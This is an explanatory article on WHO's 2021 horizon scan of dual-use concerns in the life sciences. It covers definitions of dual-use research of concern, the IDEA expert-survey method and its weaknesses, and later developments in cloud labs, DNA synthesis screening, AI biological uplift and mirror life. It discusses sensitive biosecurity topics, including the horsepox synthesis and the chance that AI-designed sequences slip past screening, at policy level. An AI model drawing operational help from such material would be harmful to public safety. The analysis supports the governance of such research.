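# The WHO horizon scan of emerging technologies and dual-use concerns in the life sciences (2021)

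## What dual-use research is and why WHO ran the scan

*Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, published by the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 October 2021, reports the results of a horizon scan, which is a structured search for early signs of things that may matter later. The scan covered developments in science and technology that people could misuse or that could cause harm in other ways. An international group of experts looked two decades ahead, scored and debated a long list of proposals, and settled on 15 priorities. Organisations run scans like this to decide what deserves attention first, so the list contains judgements about what to watch rather than predictions.

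WHO has a companion report with the same subtitle, and the two are easy to confuse. The same team organised *Emerging trends and technologies* (March 2022), which also lists 15 issues, but its separate list covers global health in general. Its experts chose topics such as vaccine distribution, telemedicine and migrant health. Being on that list does not make a topic a dual-use concern.

### What counts as dual-use research

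Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose knowledge, materials or methods could also be used to do harm. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which followed the scan, includes harm to people, other animals, plants, agriculture and the environment. Much ordinary biology fits this definition. For example, a better way to grow bacteria could help produce vaccines or biological weapons. Oversight rules therefore usually focus on a smaller category called dual-use research of concern (DURC).

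WHO and other bodies define dual-use research of concern (DURC) differently, so it is unclear how much narrower it is than dual-use research in general. The introduction to the scan, *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, which Kemp prepared for WHO, defines DURC as life-science research intended for benefit that might be misapplied to do harm. That is hardly narrower than dual-use research itself. WHO's 2022 framework limits DURC to research that someone could easily turn to harm with little or no modification. Four months earlier, however, WHO's summary of its expert consultations, *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), had made "little or no modification" part of the meaning of "dual-use" in general. The US National Institutes of Health bases its definition on what one can reasonably anticipate the research will make possible, and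 *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, an article from the same month as the scan, adopts that test. Journal publishers were still struggling with these differences when they met WHO in September 2025, according to the meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*. The scan's loose definition did have the advantage of leaving the experts free to propose much more than dangerous experiments on germs.

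Research can do harm without being misused. WHO separates misuse from accidents, such as a laboratory infection or a mishap while transporting samples. Harm can also be unforeseen. An experiment may produce a dangerous result by surprise, or an approved application may turn out badly. WHO's example of the latter is a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population, which might damage an ecosystem even after regulators had assessed and approved it. Deliberate misuse requires someone who wants to cause harm, like whoever posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001.

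The distinction matters because each risk needs a different remedy. Biosafety uses containment to prevent accidents, and laboratory biosecurity uses locks, inventories and staff checks to make theft harder. Neither helps much when the danger is a published result that anyone can read. Reducing that risk requires someone to consider the research itself, preferably before it starts, which WHO calls the oversight of dual-use research. WHO's umbrella term for all of this work is biorisk management.

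In the autumn of 2021, laboratory accidents were getting most of the attention. COVID-19 had started an argument about whether pathogens might escape from laboratories and about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* draws attention to a different danger, that COVID-19 might inspire people who want to cause a pandemic and that published research might help them.

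### Four cases that caused alarm

Kemp names four pieces of research as examples of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Nobody is known to have used any of them to hurt anyone, but they caused alarm because of what they showed was possible.

- **Mousepox.** Researchers who were looking for a way to control mice as pests accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent, and published the result in 2001. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is a relative of smallpox, and the worry was that a similar change could make a human virus deadlier.
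- **Poliovirus.** In 2002 scientists reported that they had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. This meant that guarding the existing samples of a virus might no longer be enough to keep it out of the wrong hands.
- **H5N1 bird flu.** This virus has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it spreads poorly between humans. In 2011 scientists announced a modified form that could pass through the air between ferrets, which suggested that a highly lethal pandemic strain was possible.
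- **Horsepox.** A team built this virus, another relative of smallpox, from scratch. Smallpox itself is eradicated, and the only known stocks sit in two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. If horsepox could be built, then perhaps smallpox could too.

The categories overlap, as in the mousepox case, where an unforeseen finding became a dual-use problem once other people could read about it.

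The horsepox project also exposed a weakness in the rules. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explained in *Risky Business* why American policy on dual-use research did not apply to the project. The policy did not cover privately funded work or work done abroad. Even with federal money and an American laboratory, the project would probably have escaped review, because the policy covered only a list of agents already recognised as dangerous, and horsepox virus was not on it.

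Attempts to describe the danger more generally go back to the early 2000s, and WHO recounts two. In 2004 the US National Research Council named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed and discussed before they begin, including those that would show how to defeat a vaccine or would help a pathogen spread. Two years later the council recommended a broader view that went beyond pathogens and toxins. Kemp's introduction also takes the broader view, noting that dual-use problems can come up in a range of disciplines, but all four of its examples are viruses. The 2022 framework better illustrates the breadth of what the experts were asked to consider: neuroscience that could help someone manipulate how people think or behave, and AI tools for drug discovery that could pick out toxic molecules instead of medicines.

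### What WHO can and cannot do

According to Kemp, WHO sets normative standards, issues guidance and brings interested parties together. It does not license laboratories or inspect research, and it cannot order a scientist to stop an experiment. Governments, funders, research institutions and journals make the decisions about particular projects. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but the research discussed here has peaceful purposes, and supervising such research is mostly left to individual countries. Even the 2022 framework, WHO's fullest statement on the subject, includes a disclaimer that it is not meant to be prescriptive.

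A second constraint is that WHO wants the research to go ahead. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, described WHO's role in an early project on the subject as safeguarding the public health benefits of the life sciences. The same study of a virus may be useful to both a bioterrorist and a vaccine developer. Weighing the risks against the benefits is hard even for applied research, and WHO concedes that the eventual applications of basic research may be difficult to anticipate at all.

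In its May 2022 summary of consultations, WHO reported that many countries have no biosecurity laws or regulations, and that the rules in some other countries do not suit present technology, let alone future technology. Biology is also merging with chemistry, AI and other fields, and risks can arise where these fields overlap and no biological rule applies. Some researchers also don't know about dual-use risks. The working groups illustrated this with a fictional graduate student in microbiology who knows how to protect herself in the laboratory and knows not to let strangers in, but has never heard of "dual-use research of concern". In *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (February 2026), WHO still gives the speed of science and low awareness among researchers as central problems.

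A body that works through guidance has a decent case for looking ahead, because it needs time to notice a problem, consult and write something, and governments then need time to act on it. If it starts only when a worrying paper comes out, it is late. WHO makes a similar argument for foresight methods such as horizon scans, which it says can help those who govern research to spot emerging technologies and respond in time. Whether a scan gives useful warning depends on how good the experts' judgements are.

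### From the 2010 guidance to the 2021 scan

WHO's member states passed a resolution on the misuse of biology in 1969, and the following year the agency published a report on the health aspects of chemical and biological weapons. Its concern that well-meant research could be misused came later. Tuerlings (2010), who led WHO's project on the subject, gave a talk titled *Responsible life science research for global health security*. She cited as background the mousepox and poliovirus work and the 2005 reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic.

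That project produced WHO's 2010 guidance, also titled *Responsible life sciences research for global health security*. WHO aimed to inform its member states about the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse, and proposed measures to reduce them. It wrote the guidance mainly for health researchers, laboratory managers and research institutions, and included a self-assessment questionnaire for them. The guidance covered only infectious agents and toxins, a limit that mattered more over time. It also came too early to address two of the four cases above. The H5N1 experiments became public in 2011, and the horsepox synthesis came later.

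The mandate for something wider came from WHO's Thirteenth General Programme of Work, the agency's strategy for 2019 to 2023. It instructed WHO to be "at the forefront of" new scientific fields and the challenges they bring, and to monitor and give guidance on developments at the frontier of science. Both the scan and the companion scan cite this instruction. It is broad, and the words they quote don't mention dual-use research or horizon scanning.

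In 2020 WHO's Science Division set up a Global Health Foresight function to carry out the mandate. According to WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*, the function is meant to help member states build horizon scanning and thinking about the future into their health planning, so that they can prepare for change and benefit sooner from new technology. Dual-use research was one application of this broader service, which is why the team produced two scans.

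WHO linked foresight to dual-use work from the first year. On 6 July 2020 it held a two-hour video meeting with scientific academies and research councils. The programme, *Dual use life science research DUR/C Dialogue with Academies and Councils* (2020), lists an opening presentation by Anna Laura Ross, head of the unit for emerging technologies, on the foresight function and its links to dual-use activities. The rest of the meeting was for discussing what the academies had already tried, what had failed, and what needed doing most urgently.

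This was one of three dialogues that year; the others were with publishers and editors and with research funders. WHO's list of participants includes editors from *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the head of the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, and people from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the German Research Foundation. Unlike WHO, these people can refuse to fund a project or publish a paper. WHO used the dialogues to learn how the different groups saw the problem and where they might work together, and the dialogues contributed to the 2022 framework. The record does not show that they led directly to the scan.

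WHO brought in Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as a consultant for the scan. He prepared the report with Ross and two of her WHO colleagues, Kai Ilchmann and Soatiana Rajatonirina. Kemp had just worked on a similar scan. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), published in *eLife* that May, describes how 38 participants from 13 countries proposed 83 issues, cut them to 41 and then chose 20. A 2017 version had 27 participants, all from Britain and the United States.

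The bioengineering scan covered threats as well as opportunities, such as crops for a changing climate and replacement organs grown in pigs. Some entries dealt directly with misuse. One was the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry, which the group placed more than ten years away. Another, which it expected to matter within five years, was the rise of "cloud labs", automated laboratories that carry out experiments for remote customers. The group saw a security gap because the operators of these labs may never ask what an experiment is for.

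Kemp and colleagues also looked back at the 2017 list and found several entries that had since become important. One was the use of adaptable "platform" technologies against emerging pandemics. By the spring of 2020, many of the candidate COVID-19 vaccines were built on such platforms. This is encouraging, but they picked out the successes themselves and did not go through the whole list to count the misses.

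WHO's scan used the IDEA protocol, the same structured expert survey method as the *eLife* exercise. This time, the experts had to look specifically for dual-use concerns, and in fields well beyond bioengineering.

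## How the experts were surveyed and what the method can show

The IDEA protocol is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of an older kind of expert survey, the Delphi method. In a classic Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, often for several rounds, until their answers stop changing much. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to the most senior or most talkative person.

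IDEA keeps the anonymous answers and the second round, but lets the experts talk to each other in between. Kemp and colleagues, who used it for their bioengineering scan, cite evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. In the discussion, participants clarify terms and exchange arguments, but they don't have to agree. Each then gives a second score in private, and the organisers combine the scores mathematically.

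Kemp's introduction to the scan, which CSER (his research centre at Cambridge) has put online, doesn't give the number of experts or proposals, the length of the shortlist or the dates of the discussion. The companion scan describes its own procedure in much more detail. The same team ran both exercises with the same protocol, so that description is the best available guide to how the dual-use exercise probably ran. All the figures in the next part come from the companion scan, and those for the dual-use scan may differ.

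### From 68 proposals to 15 priorities

For the companion scan, WHO began with people the organisers already knew and asked them to recommend others, a technique called snowball sampling. A short literature search supplied more names. The organisers screened the candidates to get a mix of disciplines, regions and genders. They invited 33 people, and 29 accepted. Most had a background in natural science, and six came from the social sciences.

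WHO then gave the participants summaries of earlier scans, a template for proposals and a short training document on thinking about the future. The document warned them against relying too heavily on the first information they came across (anchoring), giving too much weight to whatever was recent and easy to remember (availability), and looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. This was sensible advice, but the summaries of earlier scans could themselves have anchored the participants.

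Each of the 29 participants anonymously proposed issues that would "shape the future of global health", knowing that the group would judge them on plausibility, impact and novelty. They made 68 proposals, which fell to 58 when the organisers merged 16 overlapping ones into six. WHO estimates that the participants consulted about 270 other people, so the proposals drew on more than the participants' own knowledge, even if some of them consulted the same people.

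In the first round, the participants scored each issue with a single number from 1 to 100 to reflect both its impact and its plausibility. They also commented on the issues and noted whether they had heard of them before. The organisers ranked the issues, kept the top 27 and sent these back to the group with the comments and rankings.

The discussion took place on an online forum between 8 and 27 February 2021, with two live "summits" of two hours each. By then the group had shrunk to 16. WHO asked each participant to look into at least two issues that someone else had proposed, so that no proposal relied solely on its author's account. The participants then scored the shortlist again. The organisers recalculated the ranking, cut the list by about half and merged four of the remaining issues into two. The group agreed to stop at 15 issues.

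The group also agreed on whether each issue would become prominent within five years, in five to ten years, or later. WHO describes these time frames as consensus judgements, not calculations. IDEA protects less against group pressure here, because people can't reach a consensus in private. The time frames therefore deserve more caution than the choice of issues.

WHO did not publish the final ranking, to avoid giving "an undue sense of certainty and precision". That is reasonable, but the organisers had already used rankings to cut the list twice. After the first round, they dropped any issue ranked below 27th, however narrowly it missed.

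### How the organisers combined the scores

Some people score generously and others harshly. Some use the whole scale, while others put everything between 40 and 60. If the organisers simply averaged the raw numbers, the people who used the whole scale would have the most influence on the ranking. The companion scan's organisers dealt with this by converting every score to a z-score, which restates it as a distance from that expert's own average, measured in units of that expert's own spread:

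z = (score − the expert's average score) ÷ the expert's standard deviation

In this invented example, three experts score three issues. Expert A uses nearly the whole scale, while experts B and C each keep their scores within a few points.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60.0 | −0.41 |
| Issue 2 | 50 | 54 | 44 | 49.3 | 0 |
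| Issue 3 | 10 | 58 | 48 | 38.7 | +0.41 |

Issue 1 has by far the highest raw average, even though two of the three experts put it last. Expert A's scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 32.7, so A's score of 90 for issue 1 becomes (90 − 50) ÷ 32.7, or +1.22. Expert B's scores have an average of 54 and a standard deviation of only about 3.3, so B's score of 50 becomes −1.22. Expert C's score of 40 also becomes −1.22. These three standardized scores average −0.41, which puts issue 1 last. Issue 3 now ranks first because B and C both preferred it.

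The correction can discard meaningful differences in how experts spread their scores. Expert A may have spread the scores widely because A is the only one who knows the subject and is sure that issue 1 is far more serious than issue 3. After the conversion, A's gap of 80 points counts for as much as B's gap of eight. Z-scores also remove information about the overall level of concern. An expert who finds every issue alarming and an expert who finds them all trivial can end up with identical z-scores. A ranking made this way shows which issues the group considered more important than others, but not whether any of them is important in absolute terms.

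In the dual-use scan, too, the experts scored each issue from 1 to 100 for impact and plausibility. The same organisers probably combined those scores in the same way, but Kemp's introduction doesn't give the calculation.

### Whether the method produces accurate judgements

WHO states in the companion scan that IDEA "has performed better than other foresight techniques". For this it cites *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), which concerns natural resource management. Managers in this field often need experts to estimate facts that nobody has measured. Hemming and colleagues point out that these estimates usually come from informal and largely untested procedures, despite evidence that more structure improves them. They used a case study to show how IDEA could help when time and money are short. The study provides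 useful evidence about estimating quantities, but it did not test horizon scanning.

Other evidence comes from attempts to predict whether scientific findings will replicate, or hold up when someone repeats the study. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), groups used IDEA to estimate the probability that claims in social science would replicate. Such predictions are a good test of a forecasting method because researchers can check them by repeating the study. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022), written by people who helped develop the protocol, IDEA has helped experts make accurate predictions of this kind. Kemp and colleagues also mention early studies in which IDEA did well compared with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

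There is therefore a decent case for using IDEA instead of asking one expert, but the case for WHO's version is weaker. Participants in the replication work gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, which helps to reduce overconfidence, whereas WHO's experts gave one number. WHO's experts also had to score every issue, whatever their field. The companion scan's list includes migrant health and genetically engineered viruses that kill bacteria, and few people are experts in both. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* (2024), experts used IDEA to judge how well African animals and plants survive under different land uses, but they could leave out the species and land uses they didn't know about.

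An even bigger difficulty is that nobody can check a horizon scan's scores against correct answers. If an expert gives a technology 70 out of 100 for impact and plausibility, no later event could show that the right score was 55. Even a clear prediction about misuse would be hard to check, since people who misuse biology have good reason to hide it, and a warning may lead governments to prevent the event it predicted. Twenty years is also a long time to wait for feedback. Finally, participants in a horizon scan have to think of the questions themselves, whereas somebody else chose the questions in the replication studies. They can therefore miss an important issue however well they score the others.

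Other organisations that run horizon scans have similar problems. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists the interpretation of early signals as a continuing challenge and calls for robust standards. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, is not hostile to the practice, since it wrote the paper to help governments use horizon scanning.

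### Who took part, and what the group tended to leave out

WHO admits several weaknesses in the companion scan, including the small size of its 16-person expert group. It would have liked a larger group with more people from regions such as Africa. All six WHO regions were represented among the people who were invited and proposed issues. But according to the list of participants, nine of the 16 who stayed to the end worked in Europe, four of them in Britain, and none worked in Africa or Latin America. One of the 16 worked at CSER, as Kemp did. The group that chose the final 15 issues was therefore less varied than the group that proposed the original 68.

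Recruiting through contacts is common, but it makes this kind of imbalance more likely because people tend to recommend others whose work they know. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025), a later exercise that also used IDEA, had 33 participants recruited by the project team and by snowball sampling. They came from eight countries, all of them rich except Brazil.

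Tucker makes a more political objection in *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025), which analyses eight WHO foresight documents, including both scans. He argues that WHO controlled the choice of experts, the methods and the framing, and that the experts' participation lent legitimacy to priorities WHO already had, though he doesn't claim that the experts were passive. He also notes that the published documents contain only the ideas that survived selection, and that reviewing the discarded ones would be valuable. This last point applies to any horizon scan. His broader argument is harder to apply to the dual-use scan, because he was studying how WHO talks about AI and found only one relevant passage in that scan.

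COVID-19 affected the companion scan too, delaying every stage because many participants were in demand elsewhere and ruling out meetings in person. WHO thought that not meeting face to face made participants less likely to sway each other, but also made the discussions less thorough. The pandemic may also have influenced what the experts considered important. They agreed most strongly on vaccine distribution, pandemic preparedness and telemedicine, all of which were in the news every day. This looks a lot like the availability bias that the training document had warned them about. But the pandemic also gave them good reason to consider these topics important, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

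The most serious weakness for an exercise meant to give early warning is a bias against new ideas. Every issue in the companion scan had a novelty score, apparently the share of participants who had already heard of it. No issue that scored below 60% reached the shortlist, so ideas unfamiliar to a large part of the group were eliminated before anyone could discuss them. The order of the steps made this worse. The experts scored the long list before doing most of their research and debate, so they had little more than a written description by which to judge an unfamiliar proposal.

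WHO says that Delphi-like methods, including IDEA, often fail to capture events that are unlikely but would have a large impact. Asking for a single score probably doesn't help, because an expert may give the same middling score to a likely nuisance and an unlikely catastrophe, which would then rank equally. This matters more for dual-use research than for global health in general, because most of the alarm over the mousepox and horsepox experiments was about something that will probably never happen but would be terrible if it did.

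The organisers reply that people should see the companion scan mainly as a way of setting priorities for WHO. They write that the aim is "not to predict events or to identify highly novel developments" but to spot trends early enough to act on them. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to judge the list as a set of forecasts. It is a less convincing answer to the problem of novelty, since WHO had told the participants that novelty was one of the criteria. Setting priorities also involves some prediction, because an expert who calls one danger more plausible than another is making a claim about the future, even without giving a probability.

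### How much the experts disagreed

An issue could make the dual-use scan's list of 15 priorities without the experts agreeing on it. Their scores for one of the 15, the lack of a global framework for governing DURC, reportedly ranged from 1 to 99.

Differences in scoring style can't easily explain a range of 1 to 99. Whoever gave the 1, the lowest possible score, could not have scored any other issue lower, and whoever gave the 99 had almost no room to score one higher. Unless one of them gave nearly every issue the same score, at least two experts disagreed about whether this issue belonged near the top of the list or at the bottom.

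It is less clear how many others shared either view. The companion scan charts its second-round scores, with a box marking the middle half of the scores for each issue and lines running out to the lowest and highest. If the range of 1 to 99 comes from the ends of such lines, two people could have produced it while everyone else gave similar scores. The width of the box would better show how divided the group was.

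The question itself may have caused some of the disagreement. Asking how plausible a new technology is and how much impact it would have is fairly clear, but the lack of a global framework was already a fact. One expert could reasonably have scored it high because it was certain and affected everything else on the list, while another scored it very low because a framework without legal force would change little, or because the gap was already well known. IDEA allows such differences because it doesn't require experts to agree. But once the organisers average the scores and publish an unranked list, a priority that nearly everyone supported moderately looks the same as one that most of the group thought vital and a few thought worthless. WHO would need to know which it was before asking governments to act, because governments may well raise the same objections as the experts.

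## The fifteen priorities and what has happened since 2021

The experts' 15 priorities include several technologies, a way of planning research, and a gap in international rules. The table below lists only the six priorities that later publications identify clearly. The last two entries use the scan's own names, and the other four are descriptions.

| Priority | Type | When the experts expected it to matter |
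|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratories | Technology | Within 5 years |
| Synthetic genomics platforms | Technology | Within 5 years |
| Computational methods, including deep learning | Technology | In about 10 years |
| Research on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19 | Research practice | Within 5 years |
| Safety by design in dual-use research projects | Research practice | Not confirmed |
| Continued lack of a global framework for DURC | Governance gap | Not confirmed |

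The time bands for the three technologies come from Sett (2024), in *Dual-use research of concern guidelines*, a handbook for the European Virus Archive, which distributes viruses to researchers. Research Professional News, a trade publication, quotes the scan's five-year horizon for SARS-CoV-2 research. The ten-year figure is approximate because Sett was summarising. If the dual-use scan used the same bands as its companion scan, "in 10 years" could mean either of the two later bands.

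Someone writing about dual-use risks in 2024 had good reason to mention the priorities that still looked important, so these six are probably not a random sample. The full list might make the experts look less farsighted.

### Technologies

A biotechnology company used to need its own laboratory, equipment and specialist knowledge. Kemp and colleagues described in their bioengineering scan how cloud labs and similar services lower these barriers. This could help a small team with little money, but also someone who wants to cause harm and could not get a job in a laboratory. Traditional biosecurity relies heavily on controlling who enters the laboratory and who handles the samples, but cloud lab customers can run experiments remotely without doing either.

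A synthetic genomics platform is a set of tools for assembling whole genomes, including those of viruses, from manufactured DNA. According to *Dual-Use Quickscan*, an article about a self-assessment tool for researchers, scientists used one to reconstruct SARS-CoV-2 quickly and share it early in the pandemic. Such a platform can produce viruses with large, complex genomes in as little as a week, which greatly helps people developing tests and vaccines. It also raises the same worry as the poliovirus and horsepox projects. The horsepox team bought its DNA fragments from a commercial supplier, as the World Economic Forum noted in a report on DNA synthesis, so suppliers are an obvious place for safeguards.

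The third technology is deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most current AI. It can help researchers find drugs and design useful proteins. The concern, as Sett explains it, is that these methods may produce dangerous knowledge without laboratory work, which leaves a biosafety committee with nothing to inspect.

### Research practices and governance gaps

The scan warned that an "influx of funding" in response to COVID-19 could lead to better countermeasures against the virus, but also to the discovery of "more virulent strains". The two are hard to separate because vaccine developers need to know how a virus infects cells and evades immunity, and Sett gives these subjects as examples of knowledge that someone could misuse. Even if nobody has bad intentions, funding more laboratories to work on a pandemic virus can lead some of them to findings that would be dangerous if misused.

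The scan's list of concerns includes a remedy, "safety by design", which means examining a project's benefits and risks thoroughly at the planning stage. According to the scan, this may improve the design and expose problems early. In practice, Sett writes, researchers often don't consider dual-use risks until they are ready to publish. By then they have their results, and a journal can do little more than reject the paper or ask for changes. In September 2025, WHO and publishers discussed author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases, which are useful but all come late in the research process.

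Early review has limits too. The mousepox researchers were trying to control mice, and a committee reading their proposal might well have seen nothing wrong with it. Sett recommends checking for dual-use risks throughout a project, because research questions change and experiments give unexpected results.

The priority on the lack of a global framework reportedly drew scores from 1 to 99. According to the scan, rules, norms and laws on DURC remained fragmented between countries and between the groups involved in research. Axios' *Pressure mounts to keep tabs on powerful biotechnologies* (2021), published three months before the scan, reported that there was no registry of research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Axios that such research needs international oversight because a mistake would have global consequences.

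Scientists disagree about what the rules should say. Some argue that enhancing a virus can show whether it is likely to cause a pandemic, while others want to ban these experiments. A shared framework could still require countries to review and report such work, but it could not easily specify which experiments to allow.

The scan also discussed misinformation, though perhaps not as a separate priority. WHO cites the scan in the 2022 framework for the point that false information can directly affect dual-use research, because people may misinterpret or misrepresent scientists' work. The danger here comes from false claims about research rather than from its results. In Sett's example, the media could portray a team studying an unknown disease during an outbreak as irresponsible, even though a vaccine may depend on the team's work.

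### What a comparison with later events can show

Marking each priority right or wrong would give only weak evidence of how good the experts' judgement was. The entries are so broad that "Cloud laboratories" would look like a success if a terrorist used one, but also if the industry merely grew and people worried about it more. The experts gave no probabilities, so nobody can say whether they were too confident. The scan also looks two decades ahead, to about 2041, so an entry with no visible consequences by 2026 has not failed.

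The time bands help a little. The earliest band ended in October 2026, five years after the scan's publication, so its priorities should have become prominent by now. But prominence mostly reflects how much specialists write about a subject, and they may write more because the danger has grown or because the subject has become fashionable.

Several of the warnings were also familiar in 2021. Kemp and colleagues had flagged cloud labs the year before, and the horsepox synthesis was well known. If these subjects still matter, the experts were sensible to include them, but their inclusion doesn't show that the experts could see what others had missed.

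### Remote and AI-run laboratories

Concern about cloud labs has grown. An earlier plan for automated laboratories mentioned intellectual property and liability only in passing. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026), by the same researchers, says the past year made a much wider set of governance questions unavoidable. Capable AI models combined with remotely accessible laboratories make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments, and the paper argues that current biosecurity policy does not address the resulting dual-use risks.

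They also describe a problem of jurisdiction, since someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. One proposal is for laboratories to verify who their customers are, as banks do, and to form a security consortium like the one gene synthesis companies use to regulate themselves. However, a voluntary consortium cannot bind companies that don't join, and a malicious customer would look for those companies.

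In 2021 the obvious worry was a human customer whose purpose the laboratory never asked about. Now the customer may be an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on its own. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* proposes that a human should have to authorise high-risk experiments, and that laboratories should limit AI systems' ability to buy materials or order synthesis by themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery (2026)* suggests having a separate AI system check any genetic sequence that an agent sends to a cloud lab. It also notes that this may not be enough if the agent can send its order to unregulated equipment elsewhere.

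The experts seem to have treated cloud labs and deep learning as separate subjects, placing cloud labs in the next five years and deep learning about five years later. Much of the present concern is about the two used together. Lists like this commonly miss such combinations because experts score each entry separately. The change since 2021 is mainly in what specialists worry about, and it is not evidence that anyone has used a cloud lab to hurt people.

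### DNA synthesis and its screening

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing the requested sequences with known dangerous organisms and toxins. In February 2025 Wheeler, in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, warned that AI will probably make it possible to design new sequences that have harmful functions but don't resemble known hazards. Screening by similarity could miss them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* raises the same problem and proposes using predictions of a molecule's structure to give screeners some idea of what an unfamiliar sequence might do.

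The legal requirement for strict screening in the United States is less firm than that paper suggests. It cites two measures as mandating such screening, a presidential order of 2023 and the Senate's Biosecurity Modernisation and Innovation Act of 2026. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a Senate bill binds companies only after the House passes it and the president signs it.

So the technical concern has grown, and politicians have taken it up but have not yet shown that they can keep a rule in place. History gives some reason for caution in judging the scale of the danger. Wheeler notes that past biological attacks mostly used natural organisms or slightly modified ones. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with *Salmonella* and made 751 people ill, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Neither attack required building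 a genome, though both took place when that was much harder to do.

### Rules on risky pathogen research

The gap in international rules remains. In 2024, Sett found little or no international consensus on which policies would best address dual-use risks. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, an article from August 2026, still describes fragmented national rules, uneven oversight by institutions, and too little attention to security when research ethics committees and funders review projects. WHO had published its own framework by then, but only as guidance, which countries can ignore.

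National rules have changed more. In 2024 the US government issued a new policy on DURC and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Sett explains that it applies to federally funded research, including projects abroad. This would have closed one of the gaps that the horsepox project exposed, but privately funded research would still not have been covered. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy and suspended federal funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. American laboratories therefore faced two major policy changes in about a year, and their foreign partners had to follow them if they used American money.

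This entry hardly counts as a successful prediction, because the experts described a gap that already existed and would remain if governments were slow to act. It does look like a good choice of priority, since most of the problems it named are still there.

### The COVID-19 funding warning

The first half of the warning soon came true. Research Professional News reported that governments and funders were "pouring billions" into virus research. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, reported a sharp rise in publications on SARS-CoV-2 and related coronaviruses within about two years of the outbreak. It also reported that an American laboratory appeared interested in combining SARS-CoV-2 with genetic material from the original SARS virus of 2003 to make an aggressive hybrid.

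This is not enough to judge whether the extra money led to more dangerous strains than scientists would otherwise have found. Interest in making a virus doesn't mean anyone made one, and a laboratory that found something alarming might not publish it. No one can observe what coronavirus research would have looked like with ordinary funding, either. The scan's claim is even harder to test because it says only that the money "may" have these effects.

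### Artificial intelligence

The scan covered AI only briefly. Tucker found only one relevant passage, and Sett's summary mentions only computational approaches and deep learning. The scan came out a year before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field thought a chatbot might help someone develop a biological weapon.

A general AI chatbot can explain existing knowledge and help someone plan. A biological design tool is a specialised model that proposes new proteins, DNA sequences or other biological parts. Sett's description of risks that need no laboratory work could cover both, though it fits design tools slightly better.

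By early 2025, according to Wheeler, researchers had tested chatbots extensively, with mixed results. Early studies suggested that the chatbots gave people little help beyond what was already on the internet. OpenAI's o1 model, however, measurably helped experts, particularly by combining existing information about threats and finding obscure knowledge. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not found that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

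There was much less evidence on design tools, and Wheeler knew of no published test that directly measured their potential for misuse. She also reports that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. A newly designed toxin would be a more limited danger because it wouldn't reproduce and would act more like a chemical weapon.

If the experts did expect AI to become a serious dual-use risk only after about ten years, they underestimated how soon it would cause concern, since companies were testing their models for this risk and restricting them within four. They may still be right about the harm, because someone who gets good advice from a model must still obtain materials, do difficult practical work and avoid getting caught. Cloud labs and automation could make the practical work easier, which is another reason why putting them and AI in separate time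 bands was not ideal.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and mirror life has been a prominent concern since.

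None of the six priorities in the table is about mirror life. Read broadly, synthetic genomics could include it, because a mirror bacterium would need a synthetic genome, but the examples that Sett and others give for that entry concern copies of natural viruses. One of the nine priorities missing from the table may cover mirror life. If none does, the omission would be fairly serious for a scan meant to look 20 years ahead, but understandable, since it came out three years before the warning in *Science*.

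## How the scan was used in the 2022 framework and afterwards

WHO published the 2022 framework eleven months after the scan. The same WHO unit was responsible for both documents, which deal with the same problem. The framework lists the scan as reference 42.

### What the framework contains

The framework is non-binding guidance on managing the risks of life-science research. It sets out nine values and principles, including fairness, openness and the responsible stewardship of science, each with commitments. Under responsible stewardship, for example, people commit to asking whether a less risky form of research would be equally useful. WHO also describes tools that ten groups could use, including laws, funding conditions, training courses and codes of ethics.

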